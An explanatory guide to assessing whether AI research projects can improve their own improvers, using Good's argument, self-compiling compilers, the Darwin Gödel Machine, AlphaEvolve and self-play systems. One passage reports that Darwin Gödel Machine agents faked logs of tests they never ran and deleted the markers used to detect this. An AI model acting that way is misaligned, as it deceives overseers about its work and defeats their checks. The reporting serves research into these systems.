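# How to judge which AI research projects could bootstrap their own capabilities, and by what path

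## What it means for an AI project to bootstrap itself

An AI project bootstraps itself when its own output repeatedly improves its ability to make further improvements. For example, a research group might train a model that writes good code, have the model write better training software, and use that software to train the next model. If the next model writes better code than the first, the group has completed one round of this loop. Most software projects never complete such a loop. A better route planner, for instance, helps drivers, but its makers still build the next version with the same tools as before.

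Researchers discussed the idea of AI bootstrapping itself for decades before anyone had a system that could put it into practice. By September 2026, several leading AI companies were saying that a strong form of it, recursive self-improvement, was close, according to an Associated Press report in CityNews, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). People use that phrase to mean very different things, and some of the confusion goes back to the earliest version of the argument.

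### Good's argument and the seed AI

That version comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued from a definition, and the philosopher David Chalmers later filled in the steps that Good left to the reader. As Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reconstructs it, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

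1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design a better machine than the best that people can design.
4. People designed the ultraintelligent machine, so it can design a machine better than itself.
5. The same holds for that machine and for its successor, and if each does what it is able to do, a series of ever better machines follows.

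The "intelligence explosion" that Good thought would "unquestionably" result requires a claim about the size of each improvement, not only that improvements continue. If they shrink fast enough, the total never passes a fixed level: the series 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on never exceeds 2. Chalmers later supplied such a claim, the "proportionality thesis", which Good's five steps don't establish. As quoted in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), the thesis is that within a certain class of systems, an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design.

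Step 5 also depends on the system using its capacity to build a successor. Chalmers distinguishes having a capacity from using it, and says disaster, disinclination or active prevention could keep a capable system from building its successor. OpenAI similarly said of its own plans, in a September 2026 post quoted by CityNews, that whether to proceed must depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic choices.

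The larger difficulty in using Good's argument to judge real projects is that it starts from a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything. Good left the question of how to build that machine to research on the brain and human thought. Some critics go further and argue that self-improvement needs above-human ability even to begin, a Catch-22 that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy records in his survey, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015).

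The "seed AI" was a proposal for starting from a lower level of ability. In a mailing-list post titled *Re: seed AI*, Yudkowsky claimed to have coined the term and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. On this view, the program need not surpass anybody at first. It needs enough skill to find one worthwhile change to itself, provided that the change makes it better at finding the next. Yudkowsky was replying to Rob Harris, who had asked how anyone was going to make a program "understand", and this is most of the difficulty. A program can alter its own code without understanding what the code is for. Some computer viruses, as Yampolskiy points out, rewrite themselves to evade detection, but they don't get better at anything.

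### What gets better

When a language model drafts a translation, criticises the draft and writes a second one, it improves the output without changing itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 research papers, discusses a study of this practice across nine models and seven language pairs. The gains came mostly in fluency, style and terminology, and much less reliably in faithfulness to the original. Refined outputs "evaporate", in the survey's word, when the episode ends, and the model begins the next translation with the same capabilities as before.

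Repeated improvement against a fixed target lasts longer and looks more like bootstrapping. A genetic algorithm makes many variants of a design, scores them, and breeds the next batch from the winners. It may run for thousands of rounds and improve the design in most of them, but the procedure for breeding and scoring never changes. Yampolskiy uses Yudkowsky's term for this, non-recursive optimization, which means that one component optimizes another. Yampolskiy expects such systems to make easy gains early and then fewer and smaller ones.

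To bootstrap itself, an AI project must improve whatever does the improving, which may be a program, a model, or people and models together. Yampolskiy says such a system "gets better at getting better". In his view, buying more memory of a type the system already has would not count, but engineering a faster type would. The distinction is less clear than he suggests, because extra memory might also let a program test more designs. Both cases depend on whether the gain helps the system make further improvements.

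Chen and colleagues mainly distinguish "bounded self-refinement", in which a system improves against a fixed outside evaluator, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which it also modifies the criteria or machinery of improvement. Nearly all the papers they surveyed fall on the bounded side. Their distinction is separate from the one between improving a product and improving the improver. An agent that rewrites its own code to score higher on a fixed benchmark may be improving the same code that will do the next rewrite. A fixed target therefore does not settle whether a project is bootstrapping. One has to check whether the gains make the system better at improving itself.

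### The compiler that compiles itself

A compiler translates the code people write into instructions that a machine can run, and an optimizing compiler also looks for ways to make those instructions run faster. Since a compiler is a program, its makers can write it in the language it compiles and then run it on its own source code. In *Recursion, Magic*, Yudkowsky (2008) uses this example to show how a program can work on itself and barely improve.

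Suppose an optimizing compiler has source code S, and an older compiler that uses none of its optimizations has turned S into a working program, C1. C1 can apply every optimization that S describes, but it runs slowly because it was compiled without them. Compiling S with C1 produces C2, which does exactly what C1 does, only faster. An optimizing compiler must not change what a program does, so C1 and C2 give the same output for the same input. Compiling S with C2 therefore produces C2 again, as does every later pass.

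A self-optimizing compiler can recompile itself without human intervention, and each pass produces the compiler used for the next. The improvement still stops, because recompiling makes the compiler faster but adds no new optimization techniques, and the quality of its output depends on those techniques. *Sustained Strong Recursion* compares this to buying a single bond without reinvesting the interest.

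Yudkowsky allows an exception for a compiler that has so many possible optimizations to search through that it runs out of time and settles for the ones it has found. Speed does help this compiler, because it can search further before the deadline. Suppose the first pass makes it 20% faster, and assume (he calls this unrealistic) that 20% more searching brings 20% more gain. The second pass then raises the total gain to 24%, the third to 24.8%, and the total never exceeds 25%. Although each pass improves the next, all the later passes together add less than 5 percentage points to the first 20%. Good's argument does not rule out a series like this, which keeps rising but stays bounded.

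Yampolskiy gives a gain of 20% for the first pass, 3% for the second, and none after a few more. Neither he nor Yudkowsky measured a real compiler, so these figures illustrate diminishing gains and should not be used as estimates. To keep improving, a compiler would have to invent new optimizations. Eurisko, a 1980s program that revised its own rules of thumb, went somewhat further than a compiler in this respect, but it also stopped making progress.

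### How a model is made, and where a loop could start

Yudkowsky's seed AI was meant to read and rewrite its own source code. The code that defines a present-day language model is fairly short, and the model's abilities are stored in billions of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and which nobody can yet read the way a programmer reads a program. A self-improvement loop is therefore more likely to start in the process a laboratory uses to make the model.

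In the first stage of training, engineers gather an enormous body of text, cut it into short pieces called tokens, and have the model predict each token from those before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text and has learned facts, grammar and a good deal of programming. An existing model can help make its successor at this stage by sorting the text, writing more of it, or finding a training method that produces a better model from the same text.

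Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, such as maths or programming problems, a feedback signal scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that earned high scores more likely. The feedback signal is whatever the improver uses to judge that one result is better than another. It may come from a proof checker, a software test, a person, or a second model acting as judge. Models can also write the tasks. Chen and colleagues describe "zero-data" methods, in which a model that has been trained only on text sets problems for itself and learns from solving them.

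Engineers build a scaffold, which many sources call a harness, around the trained model. It consists of the prompts, tools, memory and code that turn the model into an agent. By the survey's definition, a model is an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when it answers once and stops. Because a scaffold is ordinary text and code, an agent can edit its own. The survey calls this the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself. It is also the closest thing in current practice to the seed AI, with the large difference that the model's weights don't change.

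The laboratory's staff test candidate models and study the failures to decide which version to keep and what to train or repair next. A model can write the tests and grade the answers. A better test improves models indirectly, by helping staff make better choices afterwards, while a faulty test leads them to make worse ones.

All of these steps use computing power, and the amount available limits how large a model a laboratory can train and how many experiments it can run in a month. AI can help a laboratory do more with the same computing power by making its software more efficient. Chen and colleagues cite FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems that discover algorithms, as cases where the discoveries feed back into the infrastructure of AI development. AI might also help to design better chips, or earn money to buy more of them.

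The loop delay, the time between making a gain and using it, varies widely among these places. An agent can use an edited scaffold within minutes. A better recipe for text training helps only at the next large training run, which may take weeks or months, and a new chip has to be manufactured first.

### The laboratory as improver

People, models and machines do all this work together, so an assessor has to decide which of them to count as part of the improver. Whether the project bootstraps itself can depend on that choice. A compiler alone stops improving itself after one useful pass. If the improver also includes the programmers who use the compiler, the improvement has continued for decades. The programmers drive most of it by inventing new optimizations, and they do that work on computers that run compiled code.

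Yudkowsky leaves room for the wider boundary by writing of smarter "agencies" rather than "agents", so as to include well-coordinated groups. When human scientists build better AI with steadily better software tools, Yampolskiy counts this as only a limited, "indirect" case, and says it cannot really be called self-improvement while the scientists themselves remain unenhanced. His objection is a reason to expect such a loop to run slowly, since the people in it do not improve along with their tools, but it is a poor reason to ignore the laboratory. If a laboratory's models let the same staff produce better models sooner, the effect on the world is the same whether or not the staff are enhanced.

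Douglas Engelbart, who pioneered the computer mouse, envisioned a team that would build tools to improve its tools. In his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky put the advantage that a computer gives such people at 10%, far too little for a runaway process. The economist Robin Hanson asked in the comments whether the figure could be so low "even at the task of creating better computer tools". Yudkowsky replied that most office work was irrelevant and that only "reinvestable improvement" mattered, meaning improvement that goes into better tools for making still better tools. Neither man had a measurement, but reinvestable improvement is a good test to apply to AI laboratories. A model that halves the time staff spend on expense claims saves money but barely helps the laboratory build better models.

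Willison (2026) reproduces a chart on his weblog that shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 by late August. He guesses that the steepest rise, from late July, began when staff gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, staff used the model for weeks before customers could. However, spending only measures use, and a researcher can spend $600 a day on experiments that lead nowhere.

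### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

If the improver can be a laboratory, it is hard to say how much of the work AI must do before the improvement counts as AI improving itself. CityNews reports that some companies count any AI feedback on improving models, while others count only AI that pursues that goal with full autonomy. By the loose definition, recursive self-improvement is years old. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. The report names no company that claims to have met the strict definition.

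Many claims fall in between. Anthropic says its Claude models lead 26% of its model research and development, where "lead" means that Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. Elon Musk said in March that each of xAI's Grok models "is built by the one before it", but also that the process was not yet fully automated. Musk's two statements can both be true only if "built by" allows for a fair amount of human work.

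Academic definitions use criteria other than autonomy. Yampolskiy requires improvements that grow more substantial over time and escape diminishing returns. Chen and colleagues call self-improvement open-ended when the system changes its own criteria or machinery for improvement. These conditions don't always coincide with autonomy. One laboratory might automate every step and still gain less from each round than from the last. Another might speed up from one generation to the next while people still approve each change.

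Here, recursive self-improvement (RSI) means the strong form of bootstrapping, in which AI does most of the work of improving AI and each generation speeds the next. Bootstrapping is the wider term and includes projects in which people still do much of the work. Closure is the share of steps in a loop that run without a human doing or approving them. Anthropic describes a similar scale in an essay that Chen and colleagues summarise, running from people writing all the code, through chatbots and coding agents, to agents that delegate to other agents, and finally to agents that design and train their own successors. According to the essay, current systems are far along in carrying out research but much less so in direction-setting, or choosing which research questions are worth pursuing.

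### The questions to ask, in order

Readers can assess a project by answering the questions below in order. The order matters because a growth estimate is of little use if the next round doesn't use anything the project has improved.

1. What does the project improve, and does that thing do any of the next round of improving?
2. Can the project tell a real improvement from a false one?
3. Does each gain make the next one easier to get?
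4. Which input will fail to grow with the rest, and how soon will it hold the loop back?
5. How did earlier projects with similar answers turn out?
6. If the project's tool works in one domain, by what steps could it extend its power to others?
7. Where someone claims that the loop is already running, what have they measured?
8. Which of the projects now under way comes out best on the questions above?

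## Find what the project improves and whether that does the next round of improving

The easiest way to answer the first question is to draw an arrow from the thing that gets better to whoever or whatever uses it, and to keep adding arrows until they lead back to the improver or there are no more to add. The route planner's arrows stop at the drivers, while the coding model's lead back through the software that trains its successor.

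Each arrow in the drawing should carry an amount, even if it is only a guess. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), a mathematical model of AI research, separates two amounts. The first is how far a gain in AI capability would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way. The second is the fraction of that rise that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches a successor system. The paper calls this fraction "operational closure". Closure can also mean the share of steps that run without a human, which is a different quantity. A laboratory whose staff review AI-written code quickly can pass on most of a gain with a person at every step, while a fully automatic workflow passes on nothing if its output keeps failing its tests. The drawing should therefore show both how much of the gain gets through and who does each step.

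### What a project can improve

Most AI projects improve one or more of eight things, which differ in how long a gain lasts and how it could feed back into whatever does the improving.

| What improves | How long the gain lasts | How it could return to the improver |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Until the task ends | Only if someone keeps them, for instance as training data |
| Scaffold | Until someone replaces it | At once, if the same agent makes the next edit |
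| Model weights | While the model stays in use | If the model helps to make its successor |
| Training data | For every model that learns from it | If one of those models produces or selects the next data |
| Evaluator | Until the system outgrows it | Through better decisions about which changes to keep |
| Algorithms | Indefinitely | If they train or run the improver |
| Chips | For years | Through more computing power, after manufacture |
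| Research process | While staff and tools follow it | In every later project |

A project can move a gain from one row to another. In STaR, a training method that Chen and colleagues describe, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, keeps the attempts that reach the right answer, and trains on them. This training turns answers that would have been lost at the end of the task into a lasting change in the weights. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think it plausible that AI already makes or curates better training data for the next generation of models in this way.

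An agent can save changes that don't help it. Many agents keep a library of "skills", written procedures with attached code that they load when needed. Chen and colleagues report that, on a benchmark for such libraries, human-written skills raised pass rates by 16.2 percentage points, while skills written by language models brought no measurable gain. An agent that writes its own skills could therefore add to its library for months without getting better at writing the next one.

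The value of an improved evaluator depends on its type, since a proof checker is far harder to fool than a model's opinion of its own work. A few systems revise the evaluator as they run. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, for example, evolves agents and their evaluators together, because a fixed test may stop being a good guide once the agents have improved.

A better algorithm helps with further improvement only if the system doing the improving runs it. A faster way to compress photographs doesn't help the laboratory that found it make the next improvement, but a better optimizer, the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training, can help directly. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which neural networks acting as optimizers began with random settings, trained one another, and sped up their own training as they got better.

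The research process is the easiest of the eight to overlook. Chen and colleagues describe how companies retrain a model on people's preferences in one campaign after another. The model retains what it has learned, but nobody accumulates knowledge about how to run the next campaign. One paper in their survey calls this failure "scientific amnesia".

### Marking who does each step

Once the arrows are in place, the assessor can mark each step as human or automatic. Chen and colleagues sort systems into three grades. In the first, a person reviews every change. In the second, an automatic signal judges the changes while people audit the outcome and control deployment. In the third, no person reviews anything. They place nearly all the research they surveyed in the second grade. But a single grade for a whole project doesn't show which steps are automatic, and a project can automate its quick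 steps while leaving the slow ones to people.

A loop's closure percentage can also mislead, because splitting one automatic step into five raises it without automating anything more. It helps to begin a new step only where work passes from one person or program to another, and to include rare steps, such as choosing the benchmark or replacing the underlying model. The three systems below all automate much of their loops, but they differ in what returns to the next round.

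### AlphaZero improved a player

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who will win. A search procedure uses these estimates to look several moves ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network would have picked alone. AlphaZero plays many games this way, trains the network to predict the search's moves and the games' results, and then plays the next games with the updated network.

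This is a real loop, and all of its repeated steps are automatic. A stronger network plays stronger games, which make better training data for the next network. The rules of the game determine who won, so the feedback is accurate.

But the loop improves only AlphaZero's play. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Hyperagents* that people designed the learning algorithms in this line of work, and that the algorithms stayed fixed. After millions of games, AlphaZero was no better at choosing a network design, a search procedure or a training rule. If DeepMind wanted a better learning algorithm, its researchers had to invent one. An assessor who hears that a system "improves itself" should ask what it improves at, and whether building the next system requires that skill.

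### The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own scaffold

Programming is a skill that people do need to build AI systems, and the Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that applies it to its own code. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. They began with a simple agent: a language model that Anthropic had already trained, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and one for editing files. From there the system repeats this cycle:

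1. A fixed rule picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark and proposes one new feature for itself.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks, and then more if it does well enough.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

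The archive keeps mediocre agents as well as good ones, and every agent in it has some chance of becoming a parent. Two ancestors of the best final agent, at rounds 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents, so a system that built only on its current best agent would have abandoned that line.

Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems from GitHub, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks the system used to compare agents. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which is the fairer measure, the best agent went from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain nearly a third smaller. The changes would be familiar to programmers. The agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best, and to keep a record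 of what they had already tried.

None of this shows a loop, since a fixed program that proposed 80 changes and kept the good ones might have done as well. The researchers tested this by running the system again with the original agent writing every modification, however good its offspring became. Scores rose in the early rounds, but the gains soon tapered off. In the full system, where improved agents wrote the later modifications, progress continued. An assessor should look for this comparison in any claim of self-improvement, because it isolates the effect of the improvements on the system's ability to improve further.

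The language model's weights never changed, so the agent could not learn new facts or new ways of reasoning. It could only make better use of the abilities that Anthropic's training had given the model. Zhang and colleagues describe the system as limited by its underlying model. When they ran the best agent's scaffold with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench score rose to 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the same model in the original scaffold. The scaffold gains carried over to a new model, which is good evidence that they were real. But the system did not produce the newer model that took the score past 50%. Zhang and colleagues leave letting the system rewrite its own training script for future work, and they do not know whether a longer run would have kept improving.

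People also set the benchmark and the rule for choosing parents, and they had a practical reason to keep the benchmark out of the agents' control. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that took part in the work, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that an agent sometimes wrote a fake log of tests it had never run and later treated the log as proof that its code worked. When the researchers scored agents on avoiding this, some agents deleted the markers that the scoring program used to detect it.

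### Systems that also edit their way of improving

The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on its benchmark testing coding, the same skill an agent uses to edit itself. An agent that gets better at the benchmark therefore tends to get better at editing agents, whereas learning to write better poetry would not help it do so. The system also used a fixed procedure, which people wrote for coding agents, to turn each agent's logs into an instruction about what to change.

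*Hyperagents*, by a team that included two of the same researchers, removed that fixed procedure. It combined the part that solves tasks and the part that modifies agents into a single program that could edit all of itself. In one test, the agent had to write a reward function, the scoring rule for training a simulated four-legged robot. The starting agent scored 0.060. The best agents reached 0.213 when the modifying part was frozen in its original form and 0.372 when it could be edited, about twice the gain. These scores are medians of five runs each. In another test, which asked the agent to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers, the score rose from 0.0 to 0.710. The starting agent had scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of that rise came from learning the correct format.

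The self-editing system had a smaller advantage over an improver that people had tailored by hand. When Zhang and colleagues customised the older system's fixed procedure for the two tests, it scored 0.348 and 0.590, and the difference from the self-editing system was not statistically significant. On coding, where the older procedure already suited the task, the two systems made similar gains. The self-editing system replaced some human engineering, which raises closure, but it did not clearly improve faster than a system that already had that engineering.

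The same researchers also measured the improver directly, which few others have done. They took the modifying part from finished runs, froze it, and gave it 50 attempts to produce a better agent for a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The original modifying part typically produced no gain. The evolved versions, which had developed general methods such as keeping a memory between rounds and tracking which changes had helped, produced large gains. Even so, the language model, the tasks and the evaluation stayed fixed, and Zhang and colleagues say the results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

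Other groups reported similar results in 2026. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes SelfSearch, whose agents modify themselves by studying records of earlier self-modifications, without seeing task scores during the search. The agents' average success was higher than the starting agent's in all six reported combinations of model and benchmark. In MASS, a single model proposes, runs and judges plans for teams of agents, then trains on the records, which changes its weights. When the same model carried out plans from two generations, the newer generation's plans won 64% of comparisons, which is better than chance but far from runaway improvement.

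A loop of this form can also make performance worse. STOP, an earlier system (2024), has a program that improves other programs and then receives its own code as input. According to *Dalek* (2026), STOP's average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models. The loop was the same in both cases, so an old failure with a weak model is poor evidence of how the same design would perform with a strong one.

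The agent with the highest score may also not be the best improver. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists among the successors of the Darwin Gödel Machine, therefore guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform. An agent with a middling score can be more useful to the loop than the top scorer if its descendants do well.

When a paper about software agents has "recursive self-improvement" in its title, readers should check whether the model itself changes. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) observes that researchers in that field now use the term for loops that improve something outside a frozen model, such as its prompts, tools or memory. In one of its examples, AIDE², an outer agent rewrites the scaffold of an inner research agent and keeps the changes that hold up on benchmarks it set aside.

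### Following AlphaEvolve's 1% round the loop

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, takes a less direct route, in which some of its discoveries make training more efficient for the models it runs on. A user supplies a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs automatically. Gemini models propose edits, the evaluator scores the results, and the best programs go into a database, which the models use to propose further edits.

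*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports two results that save computing power. First, AlphaEvolve found a short formula for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory may still have idle processors, and the formula leaves less of this capacity unused. It recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources, though much of that presumably serves products other than Gemini. Second, AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, the main arithmetic of training. This made one important piece of training code 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

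If a piece of code becomes 23% faster and the whole run shortens by only 1%, that code must have taken up about 5% of the run. Even if AlphaEvolve made the code infinitely fast, the saving would be no more than that 5%. To keep saving another 1%, AlphaEvolve would have to keep finding other parts of the run to speed up.

Suppose Google uses the saving for more training. A run that would have taken 100 days takes 99, and the spare day allows about 1% more training. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the industry's effective compute, which combines more chips, better chips and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, the industry gains 1% in roughly a day and a half. The next Gemini would be about a day and a half ahead of where it would otherwise have been, and AlphaEvolve would then run on that slightly better model.

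Better models do help AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues got worse results when they swapped in a weaker one. Nobody has published how much a given increase in training helps, but a generous assumption is that the saving per round grows in proportion to the computing power behind the model. The first round would then save 1% and the second 1.01%, for a total gain of 11.0% after ten rounds. Without any feedback, ten gains of 1% would compound to 10.5%, so the feedback adds only half a percentage point. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and put the length of a round at months, so ten rounds would take years.

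This calculation leaves out other effects that could matter more. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve cut the work of tuning that training code from several months of engineering to days, though Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says from weeks to days. If the engineers spent the saved time on other improvements to Gemini, the return could exceed the 1%, but neither document measures this. AlphaEvolve also revises some of the instructions it gives its models during a run, and it did worse on a test problem without this feature. Novikov and colleagues also suggested training future Gemini models on what AlphaEvolve finds, but had not yet done so. Their figures come from May 2025 and Gemini 2.0 models, so the return per round may well be larger now. An assessor can redo the calculation whenever Google publishes a new saving.

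### Mistaking a gain for a loop

Gemini, through AlphaEvolve, helped speed up its own training by 1%, but one round of improvement does not show that the next will find anything. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) sets a stricter standard for its own experiments. The same run must produce several successive improvements, every agent must get the same evaluation budget, the gains must hold on tasks not used for selection, and the result must compare well with a human-built research agent.

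A gain must also depend on the system credited with it. AlphaEvolve proposed removing some unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, and Google included the change in an upcoming design. Novikov and colleagues report that other design software, which runs later in the process, had independently caught the same improvement, so the chip would probably have come out the same without AlphaEvolve. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) formalizes this check by varying part of the current system and testing whether the production of its successor changes. If nothing changes, that part is not in the self-improvement loop.

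The speed of a project's progress doesn't show whether its improvements help produce the next ones. In Burtsev's model, a laboratory with more chips and staff can advance quickly while each gain adds little to the next, and a self-reinforcing loop can be too slow at first to notice.

### Forgetting the people who close the loop

Judging the whole loop also means checking how a system's results get back to it, which is easy to forget when watching only the automatic part. The Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve rate rather differently on the whole loop, although they look alike while running because in both, models write programs and other programs score them.

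| Step | Darwin Gödel Machine | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the problem and the test | People, once | People, for each problem |
| Write a new version | Model | Model |
| Score it | Program | Program |
| Pick what to build on | Program | Program |
| Check and install the result | Program | People |
| Replace the underlying model | Nobody, during a run | People, months later |

Four of the six steps are automatic in one system and three in the other, but which steps people do matters more than how many. In AlphaEvolve, people do the steps that let a gain improve the system itself. Human experts confirmed that one set of optimised code was correct for every possible input, chip designers checked the circuit, and Google's staff decide when a new Gemini is ready. Without them, AlphaEvolve would still find good programs, but none of those programs would improve AlphaEvolve.

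The first row can take more human time than it appears to. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to computing on encrypted data, describes a workflow in which a programmer first writes task-specific instructions with expert guidance, supplies example code and provides the evaluator. Google DeepMind says in its announcement that it set up most of its mathematics experiments within hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that they worked for many months to discover the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would steer it to valid solutions. Both accounts can be true, because a first version of a problem is quick to write, but its flaws appear only when AlphaEvolve exploits them. Each new problem requires some of that work again, however fast the automatic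 steps become.

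## Check whether the project can tell a real improvement from a false one

A loop keeps whatever its feedback signal scores as better, and even a fairly good signal can let in more false improvements than real ones. Suppose a system proposes 100 changes to itself, of which 10 are real improvements, and its test passes 90% of the real ones and 20% of the others. The system keeps 9 real improvements and 18 false ones. A signal that was good enough at the start may also stop being good enough as real improvements become scarcer. If only 2 of the next 100 changes are real, the same test passes about 2 real improvements and 20 false ones.

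Chen and colleagues describe every self-improvement loop as a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgement. They rank these signals from most to least reliable: proof checkers, tests and other results of running code, learned judges, and the model's own confidence. Less reliable signals work for more tasks, from few at the top of the ranking to almost any at the bottom.

### From proof checkers to a model's own confidence

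A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules. A system that trains on proofs that pass can run indefinitely without accepting a false one. But the checker examines only the formal statement, and people can write the wrong statement. Suppose a programmer who wants to prove that a sorting program works requires the output to be in order but forgets to require that it contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list would pass. A checker also can't determine whether a theorem is worth proving.

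Tests run a program and compare the result with the expected one. They take few resources to run and give a clear result, but they cover only the cases somebody thought of. A system that trains against a fixed set of tests for long enough also tends to find ways to pass them without doing the task. Tests become less reliable when the model that writes the code also writes the tests, because the same misunderstanding can affect both.

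A learned judge is a model that scores other models' work. According to research that Chen and colleagues cite, such judges agree with people about 80% of the time, but they favour long answers, answers in a particular position, and answers they wrote themselves. Agreement on ordinary answers is also a poor guide to how a judge will perform inside a loop, because the loop selects whatever the judge scores highly, including answers it scores highly by mistake. Leo Gao and colleagues found that as training pushes a learned score up, true quality rises at first and then falls.

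The model's own confidence is the easiest signal to obtain. It can be the probability the model assigns to its answer, or how often the model gives the same answer over repeated attempts. This signal misses any error the model makes consistently.

Chen and colleagues find that systems with more reliable signals have demonstrated stronger self-improvement, but they call this "a qualitative pattern", "not a measured law". Where no reliable check exists, a system might improve without anyone being able to demonstrate it. Researchers may also prefer topics with checks that need few resources, which Chen and colleagues suggest is one reason some kinds of self-improvement attract far more papers than others. Either effect could produce part of the pattern even if better signals did nothing to speed improvement. The ranking is still a sensible starting point for judging a project, because each type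 of signal has known errors that a loop can exploit.

### Ten rounds of self-critique

*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) tested what happens when a model tries to improve its own answers without outside feedback. Three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash) revised their answers over ten rounds, in 144 runs covering arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. In half the runs, the model was given only its previous answer, while in the other half it also received one outside check at round three, such as a calculation or a fact check.

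DeVilling measured "informational change" mainly by edit distance, which is roughly how much of the text differs between one answer and the next. Without the outside check, it fell 55%, from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. The drop ranged from 37% for Gemini to 84% for Claude. A model that has found the right answer should stop rewriting it, so the drop alone doesn't show whether the answers improved. On arithmetic and code, where DeVilling could check the answers, accuracy stayed level or fell slightly, so the models were mostly rewording their answers without correcting them.

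In the runs with the outside check, change was 28% higher in round four than in round two. Chen and colleagues describe this as restoring "forward movement", a stronger claim than the data support. DeVilling reports no gain in accuracy after the check, and a model that has just received new information will probably rewrite its answer even if the new version is no better. The experiment is decent evidence that self-critique alone stalled in these models, but it doesn't show how much outside checking a loop needs. All three models were inexpensive ones from 2024, and DeVilling leaves open whether stronger models would avoid the problem or only reach it later.

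### Systems that set their own problems

A model can get much further on its own material if a program checks the answers. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built a system in which one model writes programming puzzles and also solves them. Each puzzle involves a program, an input and an output, and the solver must work out whichever of the three is missing. Training repeats these steps:

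1. The model looks at a few earlier puzzles and writes a different one.
2. Python runs the program, rejects it if it crashes or gives different outputs on two runs, and otherwise records the output.
3. The model attempts the puzzle several times, and Python checks each answer.
4. As solver, the model earns a reward for each correct answer. As puzzle-writer, it earns 1 minus the success rate, or nothing if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails.
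5. Training adjusts the model on both rewards.

A puzzle that the model solves once in four attempts therefore earns its writer 0.75, and one that it solves three times in four earns 0.25. This encourages the model to write puzzles that are hard but that it can still solve.

Zhao and colleagues trained a coding model with 7 billion weights in this way, and its average score on coding and maths benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-written problems scored 48.6. Its maths score rose most, from 23.9 to 39.1, even though all the puzzles were about programs.

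The model had already learned from human text and code, and some researchers think such training mainly brings out abilities a model already has. The results fit that view but don't prove it. A model with 14 billion weights gained 13.2 points, while one with 3 billion gained 5.7. On tasks resembling its training puzzles, the smaller model levelled off while the larger ones kept improving. A Llama model gained 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on human-written problems. The method excludes programs whose output varies between runs, because Python has no simple way to check their answers.

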